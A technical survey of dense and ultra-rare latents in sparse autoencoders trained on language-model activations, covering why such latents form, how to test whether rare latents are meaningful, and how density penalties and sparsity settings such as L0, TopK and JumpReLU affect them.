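One reader replying to Nanda proposed that ultra-rare latents are dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each firing lowers the latent's density $p$ by a small fixed fraction $c$. Firings occur at a rate of $p$ per token, so after $t$ tokens

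$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -c\,p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 + c\,p_0\,t} \approx \frac{1}{c\,t} \quad \text{for large } t.$$

With $c$ at 0.1%, a latent with a density of 1 in 1,000 takes a million tokens to halve in density. At a density of 1 in 10 million, halving takes 10 billion tokens, more than Bricken and colleagues used for their whole training run. For large $t$, the starting density barely affects the result, so latents that began at very different densities would end up close together. After 8 billion tokens they would all be near 1 in 8 million, about where the left-hand peak lies. That match isn't evidence for the model, because $c$ was free to choose, but the formula does show how latents dying slowly could form a distinct peak instead of spreading over a wide range of densities.

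The same reader explained the shared direction with a second argument. If training only pushes a latent to fire as little as possible, its encoder vector should approach

$$w^* = \arg\min_{\|w\| = 1}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(w \cdot x + b,\, 0)\big].$$

This is the direction whose dividing plane leaves nearly all the data on the side where the latent is inactive. Every failing latent is trained on the same data, so they would all converge on a similar $w^*$. The few inputs on the other side, where the latent fires, need not have anything in common, which would explain why nobody could interpret these latents. If several planes leave nearly all the data on one side, forbidding the first would push the latents towards another, as in Nanda's experiment.

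Another reply pointed out that MLP neurons have mostly positive activations, because their activation function cuts off negative values. This makes such a plane easy to find, since an encoder vector with only negative entries puts almost all the data on the side where the latent doesn't fire.

Nanda found the argument for a common direction persuasive but noted that once a pre-activation is below zero, lowering it further has no benefit, so the pressure comes only from tokens that still make the latent fire. The argument also predicts that ultra-rare latents should fire less and less often, but Nanda had seen the opposite late in training. About every 120 million tokens, he had been resetting latents with densities below 1 in 100,000. At around 1.6 billion tokens, the ultra-rare latents started to fire more often, and by 2 billion most had densities between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000.

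### A negative bias built from quiet neurons

In February 2024, Anthropic identified the shared direction. The encoder vectors in the cluster have almost all their weight on a few neurons in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons but also have large weights on others.

Anthropic's explanation starts with latents that never learned a useful decoder direction. When such a latent fires, the L1 penalty outweighs the gain in reconstruction, so the gradient lowers its activation. Training therefore shrinks its weights on the neurons that made it fire, until most of the remaining weight is on neurons that are rarely active.

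Those weights persist because they help keep the latent silent. The encoder subtracts the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from its input, so a neuron whose activation hardly changes gives the encoder a nearly constant nonzero input. Suppose 20 such neurons each have a value of −0.1 after the subtraction, on every token. A latent with a weight of 0.5 on each of them gets 20 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −1 added to its pre-activation every time, as if its bias were lower by 1. The gradient on an encoder vector is proportional to the encoder's input, so each update that lowers the pre-activation moves the vector further in this constant direction. The other entries of the input vary from token to token, so their contributions don't add up in the same way.

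This explains the result that puzzled Nanda most, that two autoencoders trained with different seeds learn the same encoder direction even though it doesn't represent any feature. They learn the same direction because which neurons are quiet depends on the language model. The same explanation could also account for why the ultra-rare latents in Nanda's autoencoder did not have unusually negative biases, since their encoder weights could keep them from firing instead. The decoder vectors stay close to random because a latent that fires rarely and weakly gets almost no decoder gradient.

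Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models, but presented it as an informal note and didn't publish the measurements. The account doesn't explain the late rise in density. It also depends on the subtracted bias and on using individual neurons as inputs, so it may not apply to other setups. Nanda later trained autoencoders on the MLP output of a two-layer model, instead of the neuron activations, and found fairly few ultra-rare latents. Anthropic's account would predict this, because the output mixes many neurons together, but he had also changed the language model.

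### How common must a concept be to get its own latent?

The best evidence that very rare latents can be meaningful comes from the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which concepts had their own latents. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any description specifically named the concept. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared as a separate word in data similar to the autoencoder's training set.

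Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. That is roughly 1 in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and 1 in 12 million for the largest. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

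We'd expect this pattern from an autoencoder that uses its latents where they lower the loss most. If every feature needs one latent and lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it occurs, $N$ latents lower the loss most by covering the $N$ most frequent features. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law explains the exact form of the pattern. Under that law, the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, so the rarest concept in a dictionary of $N$ latents has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

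Density therefore can't separate failed latents from meaningful ones. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, a concept whose frequency was close to the density of the left-hand peak had about a 50% chance of getting its own latent. Concept frequency and latent density can differ because a latent may fire on several tokens per mention or on related topics, but they should often be similar.

Some rare latents are also narrower versions of more common ones. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. Each of the eleven can be meaningful, but it is rare partly because the dictionary divides the topic so finely.

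Even the largest dictionary covers only part of what the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still represent the missing boroughs, since several broader latents can identify a place together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. Because the autoencoder's training data closely resembled the language model's, the test also can't distinguish concepts that lack a latent because the autoencoder saw them too rarely from those for which the model never learned a distinct direction.

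In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that most features may be too rare to recover. Claude can give information about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, while the dictionary had latents for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million the dictionary had resolved. By the rule above, covering them would take more than a billion live latents. Olah also thought there could be very many features for memorised passages. Bricken and colleagues had seen a hint of these in a chain of latents that together reproduced a stock phrase from software licences.

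Olah called such features the "dark matter" of neural networks. He thought they could be the vast majority of all features, though each was less important. He also thought features below some frequency might be impossible to resolve without far more efficient methods. However, his estimate counts facts the model can recall, and a fact need not have its own direction. If the model represents a coffee shop by combining a street, a neighbourhood and a type of business, a much smaller dictionary could describe it.

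### Making rare concepts less rare

Instead of enlarging the dictionary, one can train the autoencoder on a corpus where the concept is common. Suppose a physics term occurs once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 100,000 tokens of physics papers. If Templeton and colleagues' rule also holds for physics papers, an autoencoder trained on them would need about 100,000 live latents to have an even chance of learning one for the term.

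In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) built on this idea by training specialised autoencoders. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web corpus. They then trained an existing general autoencoder, with 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma-2b, further on the retrieved text. At the same L0, this specialised autoencoder preserved more of the language model's performance on physics text than one trained further on the full web corpus.

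Retrieving text by shared keywords worked reasonably well for papers like those in the sample but much worse for physics questions and answers, which have a different format. Retrieving text by the similarity of learned embeddings worked better for both. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions and answers, which suggests the autoencoder was learning the format of the papers along with the physics.

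Muhamed and colleagues tested whether rare concepts had benefited by listing the ten tokens each latent makes most likely and checking which tokens from the physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered considerably more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This shows that its latents promote rare words, but a latent that promotes a word might still fail to fire when the concept it names is present.

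They also changed the loss to give badly reconstructed inputs more weight. If $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on input $i$ and $N$ is the number of inputs in the batch, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big).$$

Each input's gradient then has a weight proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. At $t = 1$, an input with a loss of 5 counts about 55 times as much as one with a loss of 1. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average loss, and for very large $t$ it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In a small test with 64 latents, the tilted loss reduced the reconstruction error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error.

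Specialised autoencoders trained with the tilted loss covered more of the rare tokens, but many of their latents fired more broadly. A dictionary can evidently cover rare concepts without a separate, rarely firing latent for each. Descriptions of the broader latents also better predicted when they would fire on new text. Specialised autoencoders trained with the ordinary loss reconstructed physics text better than the baseline did, but their latents' descriptions were no better than the baseline's.

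In the most practical test, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then removed the latents most responsible for the classifier's reliance on gender. Of the four combinations of gender and profession, the one with the lowest accuracy reached 76.0% with general autoencoders and 88.5% with specialised ones. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, nearly closing the gap. Gender is a common concept in biographies, so the experiment is better evidence that specialisation helps within a domain than that it recovers rare features.

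*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) addresses rare features by changing the update rule instead of the data. A latent trains only on inputs where it is active, so the same error in its decoder vector produces a smaller average update if its feature is rarer. In SynthSAEBench, the most common features occur about 800 times as often as the rarest, so learning speeds can differ greatly. The proposed method divides out this frequency factor and improved the learning of rare features in a version of the benchmark with one latent for each of the 16,384 true features. But even the rarest of those features occurs about once in 2,000 inputs. The result may not extend to features that appear once in 10 million tokens, because rescaling updates can't make up for examples the autoencoder hasn't seen.

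### How to test a rare latent

Comparing a latent's encoder vector with those of other ultra-rare latents is a quick first test. A cosine similarity near 1 with the group's average would place it in the cluster that Nanda described. The cosine similarity between the latent's own encoder and decoder vectors is also quick to check. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as working only if this similarity exceeds 0.1. The values in that paper fell into two well-separated groups, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. Among the more frequent latents in Nanda's autoencoder, the median was about 0.5, so a working latent's two vectors don't need to align perfectly.

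A description of the contexts where the latent fires should also predict when it fires on new text, but this is hard to check for a rare concept. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short snippets, about 20 million tokens, for text related to particular concepts. The search didn't find enough examples to test the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

A match in an autoencoder trained with another seed suggests that a latent is not an accident of its starting weights. But most latents, including useful ones, may have no such match. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that matches become more reliable with more training data, well after the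 autoencoder's reconstruction scores have levelled off. A missing match can therefore mean that training was too short.

Rare latents are especially likely to lack a match in another autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear. Those that seldom did were mostly rare latents triggered by particular words or spellings, and each had little effect on reconstruction or on the language model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't regard them as mere failures, because groups of these latents occupied low-dimensional spaces that did reappear across seeds. Each autoencoder divided the same space into different directions. In that case the structure is real even though no individual latent is reproducible.

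Matching only encoder vectors would have been misleading for Nanda's cluster, because the shared encoder direction reappeared almost perfectly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match, and the cluster would fail this stricter criterion because its decoder vectors are close to random.

The last test is to change the latent's activation and observe how the language model's predictions change. These predictions play no part in training the autoencoder, so an effect that fits the latent's description is largely independent evidence for that description. When Bricken and colleagues removed their Arabic-script latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding the latent at its maximum value raised the probability of Arabic text. A rare latent's effect has to be measured on the tokens where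 it fires, because the average effect over the whole corpus will be close to zero.

### Three firings in one document

Consider an invented latent that fires three times in 10 million tokens, all in one newsletter about church bell-ringing. Suppose its encoder vector has 2,048 entries and the tests give these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the average ultra-rare encoder vector | 0.03 |
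| Similarity between its own encoder and decoder vectors | 0.9 |
| Firing contexts | Three names of bell-ringing patterns |
| Another 10 million tokens | No firings |
| Autoencoder with a different seed | No match |
| Removing the latent | Predictions get worse on two of the three tokens |

The similarity of 0.03 is about what you would expect by chance, so the latent does not belong to a cluster like Nanda's. It could still have failed in another way, as the rarely firing latents in SynthSAEBench probably did.

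A high cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is reassuring only if training produced it. Many training recipes initialize the two vectors to be parallel, and resampling points both at the same input. A latent that has hardly trained since initialization or resampling would therefore still have a similarity close to 1. A similarity near zero would be more informative, because it would suggest that the latent doesn't reconstruct what it detects.

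The firing contexts are coherent, but the three tokens come from one newsletter, so they share an author, a topic and a format. The latent might respond to bell-ringing, parish newsletters, this author's spelling or a passage the model has memorised. Accidental firings could look just as coherent, since nearby tokens often have similar activation vectors. Bouchacourt and Brison require at least five activating passages to describe a latent, so they would exclude this one.

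The three firings also provide only one independent observation of how often the latent fires. If documents that activate it occur at random, finding one in 10 million tokens is compatible with a true rate of about 0.025 to 5.6 such documents per 10 million tokens (a 95% interval). Even if the true rate is one per 10 million, a second sample of the same size has a 37% chance of containing none, so the absence of new firings would be weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

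The missing match in the other autoencoder is also weak evidence that the latent failed. Suppose 30% of genuine rare detectors have a match and only 2% of failed latents do. A missing match then lowers the probability that the latent is genuine from 50% to 42%, while a match would raise it to 94%. The 30% comes from latents of all densities and is probably too high for rare ones, which would make the missing match even less informative.

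If removing a latent were equally likely to improve or worsen the prediction of each token, it would worsen at least two of three predictions half the time. Increasing the latent's activation on unrelated prompts would be a stronger test, especially if the model then wrote about bells. But this test could also mislead if the latent had been resampled, because its decoder vector may have begun as a copy of an activation vector from a text about bell-ringing. Adding that vector might steer the model towards bells even if the model has no separate feature for them.

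A better next step would be to collect bell-ringing texts by other authors, along with parish newsletters that don't mention bells. If the latent fired on pattern names throughout the first set and never on the second, the result would support the bell-ringing description. If it didn't fire on either set, the description would be wrong, but the latent might still detect something narrower. Repeating this procedure on a few hundred randomly chosen ultra-rare latents would give a lower bound on the share that are detectors, even if some had too little evidence to classify individually.

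## Which training choices produce dense latents, and can they be penalised away?

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can differ widely in how many dense latents they have. Much of the difference comes from the sparsity rule and the number of latents active at once. A penalty on density can remove nearly all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, but it makes reconstruction slightly worse. It is much less clear whether the resulting dictionary describes the language model better.

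### A penalty that levels off

In February 2024, Anthropic reported getting dense latents while trying to cure shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to make strong activations weaker than they should be. It had replaced the L1 penalty on each activation $f$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf).$$

Near zero, this function rises with a slope of $A$, as an L1 penalty would. For strong activations it levels off at $A/B$. If $A$ and $B$ are both 1, the penalty is about 0.1 for an activation of 0.1, 0.76 for an activation of 1, and about 1 for activations of 10 and 100. The function therefore pushes a barely active latent towards zero as hard as L1 would, but puts almost no pressure on a strongly active one.

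At a given L0, the tanh autoencoders preserved more of the language model's performance than the L1 ones did, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to an excess of frequent latents, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Neither varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range nor making small changes to the architecture got rid of them, and Anthropic set the method aside.

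### TopK, Gated and standard autoencoders

In June 2024, Anthropic compared two newer designs, TopK and Gated, with its standard ReLU autoencoder, which has an L1 penalty. Both new designs reconstructed activations much better at the same L0. They also had different density histograms:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
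| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK had the most frequent latents, even at $k = 20$, where its L0 was about half that of the other two designs. Anthropic wrote that TopK and Gated both have more dense latents than the standard design, but for Gated this holds only at the 0.1% cut-off. The standard autoencoder spread its activity across a very large number of latents. Even if its 13 most frequent latents fired on every token, reaching an L0 of 38 would take more than 21,000 others, each firing on less than 0.1% of tokens.

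Dense latents were a bigger problem when more latents could fire. With $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. Some runs with a high $k$ had several latents that fired on 20–50% of tokens with no clear explanation. Anthropic also examined the densest latents of an autoencoder with 256,000 latents and $k = 20$, trained on an 18-layer model, and found that they did not seem pathological. It concluded that the better reconstruction of the new designs was best used to lower L0.

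Anthropic also softened its view of the tanh penalty, which might have been less harmful than it first seemed, at least in large, very sparse dictionaries. It later used the penalty again in its January 2025 recipe. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which follows that recipe for some of its autoencoders, gives the sparsity loss as the sum of $\tanh(c\,f_i\,\|v_i\|_2)$ over all latents, with $c = 4$.

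Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU, which has an L0 penalty, also had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated did, but no more than TopK. Even their least sparse autoencoders had fewer than 80 of these dense latents, and the sparsest had almost none. The dense latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest, though this tendency was weaker in sparser autoencoders.

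Comparison with Gated autoencoders suggests that the L0 penalty causes JumpReLU's dense latents. A Gated autoencoder whose two encoders share weights computes the same function as a JumpReLU autoencoder but is trained with an L1 penalty. The comparison isn't clean, because the Gated loss also has an extra term. When a reader later asked whether anyone had trained a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, one of the researchers replied that this gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. He guessed that it would also resolve the problem of dense latents, but nobody had checked.

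### What a firing costs

An L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation, while an L0 penalty charges the same for any firing. A short calculation shows how this can favour frequent latents. Suppose the other latents leave part of the activation vector unexplained, and the overlap of that part with a latent's decoder vector, of length one, is $a$. If the latent fires at the best strength for its penalty, the loss falls by

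$$\underbrace{\Big(a - \frac{\lambda_1}{2}\Big)^2}_{\text{L1}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{a^2 - \lambda_0}_{\text{L0}},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$ are the strengths of the two penalties. To compare them fairly, let both make firing worthwhile from the same overlap $t$, so that $\lambda_1/2 = \sqrt{\lambda_0} = t$. The gains are then $(a-t)^2$ and $a^2 - t^2$. For an overlap far above $t$ they are nearly equal, but just above $t$ the L0 gain is many times larger.

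Now suppose the dictionary has room for one more latent and there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Fires on | Overlap when firing | Average gain with L1 | Average gain with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate | 40% of tokens | $1.5t$ | $0.10t^2$ | $0.50t^2$ |
| Rare, strong | 0.5% of tokens | $10t$ | $0.41t^2$ | $0.50t^2$ |

With L1, the rare latent is worth four times as much as the frequent one. With L0 they are worth about the same, so L0 favours learning the frequent latent much more than L1 does. TopK works like L0 here because it does not penalise activation strength. A latent that enters the top $k$ displaces another, and if the displaced latent would have explained an overlap of $b$, the net gain is $a^2 - b^2$.

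Tanh is close to L0 for strong activations, so the calculation also fits Anthropic's first result. But it also implies that a large enough penalty should outweigh the benefit of any moderately strong latent, and raising the tanh penalty did not eliminate the dense latents. Anthropic concluded that the simplest theory, in which L1 works merely by accumulating more downward gradient, could not be right, and said it had no solid explanation.

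One reason may be that the tanh curve flattens as its input grows. At $Bf = 5$, its slope is about 0.02% of its slope at zero. Even a hundredfold increase in $A$ would therefore have little effect on a latent that usually fires that strongly, while weakly firing latents would get the full effect.

### How many latents should be active?

A large $k$ can produce dense latents whatever the penalty on firing. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found dense solutions in their TopK autoencoders at $k = 256$ and $k = 512$, which are one third and two thirds of the model's 768 dimensions. With $k$ that large, an autoencoder can keep much the same latents active on most tokens and use them as coordinate axes. This reconstructs activations well, but which latents are active then reveals little about the current token. According to Anthropic's summary of the same work, single latents classified text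 best at an L0 of 64–128, well below the values of $k$ that gave dense solutions.

These findings all favour a low L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a low L0 makes an autoencoder learn the wrong directions. Their simplest experiment uses synthetic data with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the other four.

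With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution even though it started there. The latents for the four other features each gained a small component along the shared companion feature's direction. Whenever one of them fired, it also reconstructed a little of the companion, which made up for some of the firings that the tighter limit ruled out.

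In a larger experiment, with 50 features and an average of 11 present, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent, especially those for frequent features. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed directions but left many latents correct. Reconstruction error can't reveal the problem, because at an L0 of 5 the distorted dictionary had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features (4.88).

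*Sparse but Wrong* does not count dense latents in its language-model autoencoders, so its evidence on density is indirect. But most features in these two experiments appear in more than 10% of inputs, so a correct latent for one of them would have to be dense. If a language model has such features, lowering L0 until the dense latents disappear could destroy the latents that track them.

The two pieces of advice conflict at realistic settings. For one middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 at around 200–250 and note that most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Anthropic found dozens of unclear dense latents even at $k = 100$, though in a different model.

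There may also be no single right L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others mixed features. They suspect some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. Changing L0 shifts the whole histogram of firing frequencies, so it can't correct both errors at once.

### Penalising density directly

An L0 penalty constrains only the mean of the density histogram. The penalty that Smith and colleagues tried in 2025 also acts on its right-hand tail. It adds a term proportional to the mean squared density, and a new setting, written here as $p_0$, fixes the density at which this term takes over. Up to constant factors, a formula that matches their description is

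$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{p}_i\Big(1 + \frac{\hat{p}_i}{p_0}\Big),$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the fraction of the current batch on which latent $i$ fires. Without the second term in the brackets, this is the ordinary L0 penalty. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent's cost changes as follows:

| Density | Total penalty, relative to L0 alone | Cost of one more firing, relative to L0 alone |
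|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 3 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 9 times |

The change barely affects an ordinary latent, but each marginal firing of a dense latent must reduce the error nine times as much for the latent to keep its density. Smith and colleagues apply the penalty's gradient only to the JumpReLU thresholds. As a dense latent's threshold rises, the latent loses its weakest firings first.

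They also considered a simpler penalty on squared densities alone. For a given mean density, the mean squared density is smallest when all the densities are equal, so this penalty would narrow the histogram from both ends. A latent with a density of 1 in 100,000 would incur almost no penalty for extra firings, and its density would drift upwards. Keeping the L0 term means every firing incurs at least the ordinary L0 penalty, which keeps the lower part of the histogram from shifting up.

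Smith and colleagues tested two values of the density scale on autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated latents with densities above about 10%, and the rest of the histogram kept its shape, particularly with one of the values. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

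In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that removing dense latents might worsen reconstruction more than the later result showed. They thought Gated autoencoders might already be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents. If so, removing these latents from JumpReLU would bring its reconstruction back to about Gated's level. The later result suggests that at least part of JumpReLU's advantage doesn't depend on dense latents, though it comes from one layer of one model.

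### Counting latents or counting firings

To test whether the new dictionaries were easier to interpret, Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from example texts. The model then used the description to estimate how strongly the latent would fire on other texts. The latent's score $s_i$ is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

Most earlier work averages such scores over latents drawn at random, which gives a few dense latents almost no weight. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent by its density:

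$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The weighted average is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing, so it reflects the scores a researcher would see when looking up the latents active on some text. In the earlier example, 20 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384 account for a tenth of all firings. If those 20 score 0 and the rest score 0.8, the uniform average barely drops, to 0.799, while the weighted average falls to 0.72.

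Smith and colleagues describe a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an autoencoder uses one latent per input dimension to reconstruct everything and assigns all its other latents to specific pairs of neighbouring words. With a large enough dictionary, the word-pair latents would give it an excellent uniform average even though they contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

On the real autoencoders, the uniform averages showed no clear pattern. Gated and TopK were slightly ahead at some settings, and the JumpReLU variants slightly behind. The weighted averages differed more. They fell for nearly all designs as L0 rose, but the autoencoders with the new penalty became more interpretable again at high L0, which Smith and colleagues could not explain. The autoencoders with this penalty tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU autoencoders. Gated autoencoders scored highest at low L0.

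Within each autoencoder, frequent latents scored lower than rare ones, but the autoencoders with the new penalty still had some latents that were both fairly frequent and easy to describe. A latent may score low because it responds to nothing in particular, or because it responds to something that is hard to describe from a few snippets of text.

### Could the penalty just split dense latents?

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their penalty was an improvement. They had not tested it on practical tasks such as steering, and some dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted. They also worried that training might split a dense latent into several sparser ones that are no easier to understand.

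The formula rewards this strongly. Suppose a latent fires on 40% of tokens, and eight latents with the same decoder vector replace it, each covering a separate eighth of those tokens:

| | One latent at 40% | Eight latents at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to L0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction | the same | the same |
| Penalty with $p_0$ at 10% | $2.0\lambda$ | $0.6\lambda$ |
| Latents above 10% | 1 | 0 |

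The split reduces the penalty by 70% and leaves no latents at the right-hand end of the histogram, although the dictionary still contains the same direction. Real encoders may not be able to divide the tokens so neatly, but an imperfect split would also lower the penalty.

Splitting the low-scoring latent into eight pieces would raise the weighted average over firings only if the pieces were easier to describe, which they might well be. One piece might fire mainly in source code and another mainly in dialogue, and a language model could describe both contexts accurately even if the model under study used a single direction in both.

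Smith and colleagues suggest that Gated autoencoders may split dense latents too. This would explain why Gated has fewer latents than JumpReLU that are active more than 10% of the time, but not fewer that are active more than 1% of the time. The counts would look the same if Gated had learned different features, so they don't show whether it splits dense latents.

A reader of the write-up extended this objection, suggesting that dense latents might be axes of a space that the language model uses on most tokens, or parts of a common feature with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable individually. If so, breaking them into sparser pieces would move the dictionary away from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved.

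The reader also thought the penalty lacked a principled basis. The usual sparsity loss is related to description length, the amount of information needed to specify an activation vector, but the reader saw no obvious reason why the spread of densities should matter as well as the mean.

The eight-way split cuts the penalty by 70% but more than doubles the length of the part of the description that records firings. Stating whether the original latent, with a density of 40%, fires on a token takes 0.97 bits on average. Stating which of the eight separate latents fires, if any, takes 2.17 bits, because each firing needs another three bits to identify the latent.

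The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible. They had published the penalty as an idea that others might find useful, without claiming that it was better than ordinary JumpReLU training. But they defended ad hoc training methods, saying that these have a long record of working surprisingly well in machine learning, provided the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader agreed with that condition but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet it.

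The reader has the stronger case in the remaining disagreement, which is with the evaluation. The scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent fires, not whether the language model uses the latent's direction as a unit. Evidence about the model itself could be more informative. For example, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that dense latents from different seeds span similar spaces even though the individual latents differ.

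### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it trained all of them with an additional penalty that prevented high-frequency (dense) latents from forming.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a somewhat different arrangement from the original one. The main sparsity penalty now keeps the number of active latents near a chosen target $L_0^{\star}$:

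$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\star}}\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^{\star}\big)^2.$$

This term is squared, but it still depends only on how many latents fire on a token, so it doesn't stop the same few latents from firing every time. A secondary penalty targets the frequent latents. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of it to eliminate every latent with a firing frequency above 10%, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In the autoencoders for the 1-billion-parameter model, the more frequent of the remaining latents were still slightly less interpretable.

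The same autoencoders use a Matryoshka loss, which encourages general concepts and can therefore conflict with penalising dense latents. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which announces another collection for Gemma models, predicts that Matryoshka training will be much better at finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. In standard autoencoders, more specific latents tend to take over some of a general latent's firings, a problem known as feature absorption.

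A strict 10% limit would rule out some latents that are easy to describe, such as one that fired on every noun, because nouns make up well over 10% of the words in ordinary English text. Nor would the absence of dense latents from a dictionary with this limit be evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense features.

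## Do dense latents come from the model or from the autoencoder?

Whether a penalty on dense latents improves a dictionary depends on where these latents come from. Training the autoencoder might favour latents that fire often, whatever the activations contain. Or the language model may represent some information in the same few directions on most tokens, in which case an autoencoder needs frequently firing latents to reconstruct it.

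One way to test the two explanations is to remove the dense latents' directions from the activations and train a new autoencoder on what remains. The new autoencoder should form dense latents in other directions if autoencoder training causes them, but few or none if they come from the model, because nothing is left for them to reconstruct. Dense latents that come from the model should also occupy the same part of activation space across random seeds and persist with longer training.

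### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested the main prediction on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer:

1. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream, using 1 billion tokens of text.
2. They found the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and the subspace these latents span, which contains every vector that a weighted sum of their directions can produce.
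3. They removed the part of each activation vector that lies in this subspace.
4. They trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the third step replaces each activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x.$$

For example, if the dense latents spanned the first two of three dimensions, (5, −2, 0.3) would become (0, 0, 0.3).

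Removing any set of directions might change how many dense latents form, so Sun and colleagues trained a third autoencoder as a control. For this one, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

At both sizes, almost no dense latents appeared after the dense subspace was removed, while the control had far more. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the workshop version, also reports that no new dense latents formed.

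This is strong evidence against the idea that training produces dense latents whatever the activations. TopK doesn't penalise frequent firing, so nothing in the loss discouraged new dense latents. With $k$ fixed, the firings that had gone to dense latents went to sparser ones instead. In contrast, when Neel Nanda ran a similar test on his ultra-rare cluster, ruling out its direction, a new cluster formed.

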